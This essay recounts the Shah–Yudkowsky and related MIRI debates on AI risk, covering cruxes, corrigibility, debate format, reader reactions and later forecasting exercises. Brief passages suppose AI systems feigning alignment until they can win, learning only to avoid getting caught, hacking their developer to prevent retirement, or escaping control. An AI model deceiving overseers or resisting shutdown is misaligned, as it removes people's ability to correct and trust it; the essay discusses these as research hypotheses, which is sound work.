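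Yudkowsky thought the bias lay on the other side. He cited experiments in which people's expected case looked just like their best case, and reality turned out worse than their worst case. He said that even in computer security few people have what Bruce Schneier called the security mindset, the habit of asking how a scheme could break instead of imagining how it could succeed. In his longest comparison, he said that the strains and temperatures in a rocket are so large compared with what the materials can bear that every rocket tends to explode unless its engineers prevent it in every respect. People wrongly think an explosion requires an unusual mistake. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, they never find that the steel was stronger than they thought and the rocket came back with fewer scratches. He concluded that a good forecaster should be pessimistic enough that some surprises are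 pleasant.

The rocket analogy is a reason to expect trouble on the first attempt. By itself, it doesn't show that the trouble will be fatal, since rocket engineers test engines, lose a few rockets and eventually reach orbit. Yudkowsky answered that the first failure with superintelligence kills everyone, so optimistic beginners never get to learn caution from their failures, as they usually do in other fields.

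Shah asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to bet that alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail. Yudkowsky asked how they could possibly bet, since he was describing attitudes he already saw in people. Shah concluded that if seeing an idea fail meant that a superintelligence had killed everyone, there was nothing to bet on. Neither tried to define a smaller failure that researchers would survive and react to, although a bet on that might have been possible.

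Soares suggested that they would get further by arguing about particular cases. He also put the optimists' side better than Yudkowsky had, saying that optimists might doubt that AI alignment is one of the situations that turn beginners into veterans, because many things work out easily and people stop noticing them. Yudkowsky agreed that specific technical arguments sometimes make progress, but he did not know how to change someone who could not see the warning signs. Shah said he disagreed with this account of people's attitudes but preferred not to discuss it because it seemed too thorny to make progress on.

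Before going to bed, Shah suggested a crux. Everyone accepted that people get only one chance with a superintelligence they cannot control, but he thought Yudkowsky might also believe that people can learn almost nothing about such systems by working on ones they can control. Shah mostly rejected this belief, but thought it would explain much of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence if they held it. He offered three possible grounds for it. The weaker systems might respond well only because they lack the core of general intelligence, they might already be misaligned and behaving well until they can win, or progress might be too fast for anyone to study the last safe examples.

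Yudkowsky replied that early failures do tell researchers something. When the Dartmouth project of the 1950s failed to produce strong AI over a summer, its members learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI. Yudkowsky did not say what early successes are worth, which Shah also needed to know, and none of the others took up that half of the question.

A later post, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, returns to Shah's complaint. It grants that people are basically right to distrust such confidence about something that has never happened, unless someone addresses the distrust directly, and it links MIRI's confidence to its work on corrigibility. One reader objected that these problems hardly affect how agents built on language models behave, and invited anyone to predict that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would try to hack Anthropic to prevent its retirement.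 How reassuring this is depends on the crux Shah proposed, because Sonnet 4.5 is a system people can control.

### What writing helped with and what it made worse

Because the debate was in writing, the participants could check each other's exact words. On 13 November, when Yudkowsky argued that a network doing science must have something goal-directed inside it, he described the goal as prediction. The word could mean guessing the next words, which is what training rewards, or explaining some part of nature, as a scientist does. Shah first assumed the scientific sense, then decided he had misread, and then heard from Yudkowsky that both were involved. Shah then pasted the original sentence back and asked what the word meant there. It meant the scientific sense, as he had first assumed.

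Writing also made it easy for other people to help. Soares rephrased Yudkowsky's argument about CIRL, and Yudkowsky endorsed the new version with a "+1", so Shah knew he could rely on it. Requests for concrete cases helped too. Jaan Tallinn, who was following along, felt that the discussion of a scaled-up MuZero had made more tangible progress than the abstract one about goodness and corrigibility. But when Yudkowsky offered to make up "weird false specifics" about the goal such an AI might acquire, Shah decided that invented details probably would not change his mind about how hard alignment is.

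Some messages crossed. On 6 November, Yudkowsky was still responding to a definition when Shah, in the same minute, proposed dropping it and returning to an earlier point. The next day, Shah said twice that he was not seeking credit for CIRL. Eighteen minutes after the second time, Yudkowsky explained at length that he had written the idea down in 2001, and Shah had to repeat himself. The effort to understand each other was also uneven. Shah summarised Yudkowsky's views and took a test on MIRI's, but nobody took a test on Shah's. When Yudkowsky recommended an earlier chat as relevant to Shah's questions, Shah found that it hardly addressed them. Shah supposed that Yudkowsky was unclear about Shah's beliefs, and thought this understandable because Shah had been the one asking the questions.

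Shah's bedtime limited all three chats. The chatroom stayed open between sessions, which gave him time to write careful summaries but also let unanswered messages pile up. By the afternoon of 7 November, Yudkowsky doubted he could usefully go back over everything that had scrolled past. He complained that the conversation now had "Pending Replies instead of Scheduled Work Hours", and thought perhaps they should not have such a general chat in future.

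In a note he later added to the top of the log of his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that he had arrived with things he wanted to say while Ngo had arrived with questions, so his replies could look evasive. He thought it would have been better if both had first stated their positions, or if he had only answered questions. Shah's emailed summary partly solved this problem, because it set out both sides before the chat began. The format was still improvised. In a later chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky said they had been "very much winging it".

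His other note was about summaries, which he expected most people to read instead of such a long dialogue. He asked people to write that he "replied that" something was so, rather than that it was his "main idea" or "key point", because this reports what they saw instead of guessing at what is central to his thinking. He had been blunter in comments to Ngo in September. He suggested that calling an idea central to MIRI's thinking can make MIRI look obsessed with something odd. He added that it can also flatter summarisers, who then don't have to consider whether MIRI keeps returning to the idea only because they have missed it. Ngo replied that he had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up.

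The request makes summaries more accurate but cruxes harder to find. After agreeing to drop "main argument", Shah asked whether the argument was one of several independent reasons for expecting doom, so that refuting it would change almost nothing, or the main one after all. He thought his readers would want to know too. Yudkowsky did not answer this in the log, so Shah could not tell how much refuting the argument would matter.

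The 13 November session left a larger question unanswered. Near the end, Shah suggested that another possible crux was whether arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms are more trustworthy than arguments about what its training selects for, but he put that discussion off to another day. In his last message, he asked why a capable AI would have bad goals, but Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then. Yudkowsky later followed up, and the log shows that Shah responded with an emoji but no written reply.

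## What did the participants and readers make of the debate and its format?

At the start of March 2022, MIRI invited public questions about the whole series, and a reader who posts as Signer asked what the discussions had been for. Signer's point was that almost everyone involved seemed to give at least a 5 percent chance to AI killing everyone, which was already reason enough to start coordinating on safety. Shah answered that he had wanted to learn the model of the world behind Yudkowsky's probability of doom, and that changing his own estimate had not been one of his goals. He thought that coming to believe a new model would probably have mattered more than a full year of his other work, because it would have changed what he worked on. Yudkowsky's model seemed to imply that Shah's research was useless.

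Shah had not really expected the debate to convert him. He said he was bad at noticing changes in his own views and couldn't easily point to any, but he was confident that he would now do significantly better at an Ideological Turing Test on Yudkowsky's views. Nobody checked this beyond the short test Soares had given him in November. When another reader asked for numbers, Shah named 2030 as the year with a 10 percent chance of AGI, and put the chance of doom at 20 percent if it arrived then.

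Ngo reported that his own debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky, but he advised against more debates like it. He thought that he and Yudkowsky kept running into their different attitudes to high-level abstractions, which are hard to identify, let alone resolve. He suggested that people instead try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to derive its conclusions themselves, then look for new explanations of those conclusions that would expose clearer cruxes. Christiano attributed most of the difference to communication style. He also thought Yudkowsky oversold his way of thinking about the future, and said he had been drawn into the discussions for that reason.

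### What the question session added

Some answers in MIRI's session were clearer than anything in the chats. Shah explained that he usually imagines the danger ending when researchers find a cheap way to align AI, nearly everyone adopts it, and regulators catch those who don't. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would count as a pivotal act, but that nobody would find such a method in time. On this account, their disagreement about pivotal acts comes down to how hard alignment is. Byrnes suspected that another crux was whether one bad AI, built accidentally by a secret military laboratory, could defeat all the others if almost everyone else had built well-behaved ones. Shah agreed that this mattered, though less to him than the difficulty of aligning highly capable systems.

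Another reader finished the dialogues still "very vague" about why AI that does useful alignment research must be dangerous. Part of alignment looked like a mathematical problem to this reader, so perhaps a program could simply search for the proof. Yudkowsky answered that people have no such theorem to give a program. He asked how anyone would state a theorem that an AGI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world, and said that whoever could state it had done "250%" of the work. Soares said that one can easily define a procedure that takes a complete description of how actions lead to outcomes and picks the best action, but the definition is no help without the description and a way to score the outcomes. The reader, who had asked about the exact step that was unclear, found this helpful and dropped the idea after a few short messages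 among the three of them.

Another reader, posting as dxu, wrote that after some of the later dialogues they were less convinced that they knew what corrigibility was, and asked anyone involved in inventing the term to explain it. The replies offered several conflicting definitions.

### Length, fiction and concreteness

The most common practical complaint was length. One reader admired the transparency of the conversations but pointed out that the series ran to 198,846 words, as much as a decent-sized novel, according to the count on LessWrong, a forum where MIRI also posted it. The reader asked whether anyone planned to invest in summaries. MIRI already offered short ones, along with audio versions. Bensinger said he would not try to distil the series himself, and that he would rather see partial summaries that go deep than a complete but shallow one. He also wanted summarisers to focus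 on their own views, including their objections and what had changed their minds, instead of trying to be impersonal. A reader's wiki page roughly follows this plan, with one column for what each conversation covers and another for the reader's thoughts.

Ben Pace of LessWrong considered turning the logs into a little book, and thought the long negotiation over bets between Christiano and Yudkowsky most needed condensing. Another reader wanted a list of the fundamental points on which the opponents agreed, which would have been quick for Shah and Yudkowsky to write and useful to newcomers. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, "curated" the question session (the site's way of featuring a post) and called the entire sequence quite valuable.

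Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected to a passage in the Shah log where Yudkowsky introduced himself as a time-traveller from a world where early hopes failed and ten smart researchers did not solve alignment in one summer. Turner knew this was tongue-in-cheek, but complained that Yudkowsky was asking readers to believe in a disaster on the word of someone who had lived through it. Turner noticed himself starting to believe it and had to make an effort not to. The objection is fair for this passage, since an invented witness is not evidence. Yudkowsky did tie the joke to a real case, the Dartmouth project, but one failed summer supports only the claim that beginners underestimate hard problems.

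The first chat in Shah and Yudkowsky opens with another provocation. Yudkowsky describes himself as one of the last living descendants of a lineage that knew how to say anything concrete, and names the physicist Richard Feynman as someone who had watched the skill die out. Many readers treated concreteness as a skill they might learn. One recommended stopping after every sentence of a technical paper to sketch an example of what it might mean. Another remembered a class Yudkowsky had once taught called "Be specific!", and a third thought debugging complex systems would help, because a vague guess about a bug is no use.

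The other debaters were less willing to credit Yudkowsky with being more concrete. Ngo remarked that when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast machine learning over the next decade, the roles were reversed, with Christiano offering specifics. Shah said, correctly according to the log, that he had answered every request for concreteness with a fairly concrete answer.

### One future or many

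The longest argument in the session started with a reader, Vaniver, who felt that Yudkowsky spoke from a single coherent picture of the world, his "mainline", while others said things that were merely not absurd. Vaniver wondered whether the others thought differently or just expressed themselves differently, or whether Yudkowsky was only more confident that his narrow models applied broadly.

Shah rejected the description. In his long answer in MIRI's session, he said he tries to hold a probability distribution over many futures, and that "maybe X happens" means the futures containing X have a non-trivial share of the probability. He was willing to have a mainline about whether rain will wet the pavement, but for something as uncertain as the future of AI, picking one story and reasoning from it seemed to him like throwing away all the other hypotheses.

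Soares replied that the criticism was about consistency. People keep track of many futures by listing properties, then lose sight of which properties exclude each other, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both even and odd. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not show that such a number exists. The remedy is to give one example that has every property at once, and Soares said that almost nobody visibly tries this for hopeful AGI futures. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, added that the example need not be likely, since its purpose is to check that a set of assumptions can hold together and to show which details they leave open. Shah agreed that this was very useful, but said he would never have called it a mainline prediction.

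Vaniver and Shah then argued over whether reasoning from separate properties makes people too optimistic. Multiplying probabilities as if the properties were independent gives a 25 percent chance (½ × ½) that a whole number is both even and odd, when the true figure is zero. Shah pointed out that the same method can err the other way. It gives a 12.5 percent chance (½ × ¼) that a number is both even and divisible by four, when the true figure is 25 percent. The direction of the error depends on whether the properties tend to exclude each other or occur together.

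He granted that a bias appears when people search through many proposals. For example, suppose ten alignment schemes all depend on the same fact, which has a 10 percent chance of being true. Someone who treats them as ten independent chances will calculate 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, although the chance that any of them works is at most 10 percent. Shah said he did not reason this way.

Vaniver's example was plans for growing meat in bioreactors, which, as he read one analysis, needed the reactors to be much bigger for some purposes and much smaller for others. Shah's was OpenAI Five, a program that beat strong human players at the video game Dota 2. People had listed so many abilities it would need, from long-range planning to teamwork, that success looked improbable, but a fairly standard learning algorithm produced them all together. Shah was right about the arithmetic, but that doesn't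 show which example alignment resembles. Yudkowsky argued that usefulness and corrigibility conflict, as the bioreactor size requirements do, so the argument about how to reason led back to the original disagreement.

Vaniver also worried that people kept inventing alignment schemes and leaving Yudkowsky to find the flaws. Shah said he didn't work this way, and he expected that Christiano and Ngo didn't either. He said he looked for flaws in his own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses, and usually didn't ask for them because he didn't expect them to be useful. Vaniver apologised for the framing but still thought Yudkowsky was right about many of the particular problems.

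### Should such conversations be public?

Bensinger later defended publishing unredacted logs in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that polished writing tends to hide the real causes of a belief behind reasons that look more respectable. He thought that researchers in a field as young as alignment often notice a pattern before they can justify it, and that they need to compare those hunches. He added that polished documents go through many reviewers, who each nudge the text towards what everyone else thinks, so readers may count one opinion several times or believe in a consensus that does not exist. He also wanted people to see any flaws in his own reasoning so that they would know how much weight to give his views.

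His critic in that exchange accepted that seeing people think can be instructive, but said that showing one's thinking clearly also takes polish, and that vague hunches and overlooked pitfalls do the most harm where people disagree most. The critic also doubted that a well-known group encourages newcomers by publishing rough work, since readers take such a group seriously whatever it writes. Flawed criticism from such a group, the critic added, may silence people with less standing. The critic would have been "way more excited" to see more theory from MIRI than more dialogues.

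Another researcher, who had spent years on the question of whether an AI might only pretend to be aligned, thought such matters could be discussed well only in private, in-person conversation, and that nobody should expect a short chain of comments to overturn years of thought. Turner disagreed. In early 2022, arguments from the researcher Quintin Pope had led him to abandon in two weeks the whole view of alignment he had spent four years building. Most of those arguments reached him in writing, through comments in shared documents. He suspected that people in comment threads resist changing their minds because they are trying not to look wrong. His case shows that writing can change someone's mind, but it doesn't show that an audience helps.

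Another drawback of publication is that participants may hold things back, and readers of a log cannot see what was left out. One reader guessed that MIRI had not published chats earlier because they often depend on details people are nervous about stating in public, and that MIRI had come to care more about making its pessimism credible.

Bensinger has continued to post private exchanges. In one, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, tells Bensinger that he first took his account of a third person's views for a dishonest or sloppy straw man, but now thinks Bensinger was genuinely confused. In a public quarrel, Shlegeris could easily have kept arguing on his first assumption.

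### What people tried next

MIRI had called the format useful and promised more of it. Alexander and Yudkowsky changed it slightly for the follow-up chat. Alexander brought an agenda and asked Yudkowsky to signal when he had finished an answer. They agreed that both could edit the log before release and planned a break of about an hour.

Alexander asked why an AI punished for stealing would learn only not to get caught, when most children come to think stealing is wrong. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had already given children the parts to build a conscience. He estimated that the genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which perhaps 7.5 describe how to wire a brain, and that everything else an adult knows grows out of those instructions. Training a large network works nothing like this. After about eighty minutes, Alexander realized he had been confusing what evolution learns with what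 a child learns. Those two processes happen at different times and by different methods, whereas in an AI a single process does both jobs. He said he would have to reconsider all his thoughts on the subject. Shah never reported a change that specific, though Alexander had also started out less familiar with the technical details.

Soares had urged Shah to describe one hopeful future to Yudkowsky in full detail "next time you two chat". No second debate between them seems to have been published, but in the question session Shah linked to a hopeful scenario he had written in one sitting a couple of years before. A reader raised Yudkowsky's old objection that transparency tools expose a problem without fixing it, and Shah agreed that the document didn't address this.

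Shah gave a fuller story in December 2022, in a moderated text discussion with Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture. Leahy put the chance of AI escaping control and causing extinction or something similar at 90 percent, while Shah thought it less likely than not. Shah asked Leahy to define the "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well, before arguing for it, because he expected this to reveal the cruxes of their disagreement faster. In Shah's own story, AI systems take at least a year to go from incoherent to dangerous. By then, trained teams with good tools can catch and penalise unwanted behaviour, and the motives people intended turn out to be the easiest for the AI to learn. Leahy replied that this left all the difficulty for the future, because it did not explain where the tools would come from. His objection resembled the one the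 reader had made in March. The published version opens with a summary, so readers can learn where the two disagreed without reading the transcript.

LessWrong added a built-in format for written dialogues in 2023. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a much more structured exercise with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts most. Shah and Yudkowsky lacked such questions when their attempt at a bet failed. The worried group, all experts in the field, ended with a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, ended at 0.12 percent.

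Neither group moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. But when the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and how badly.
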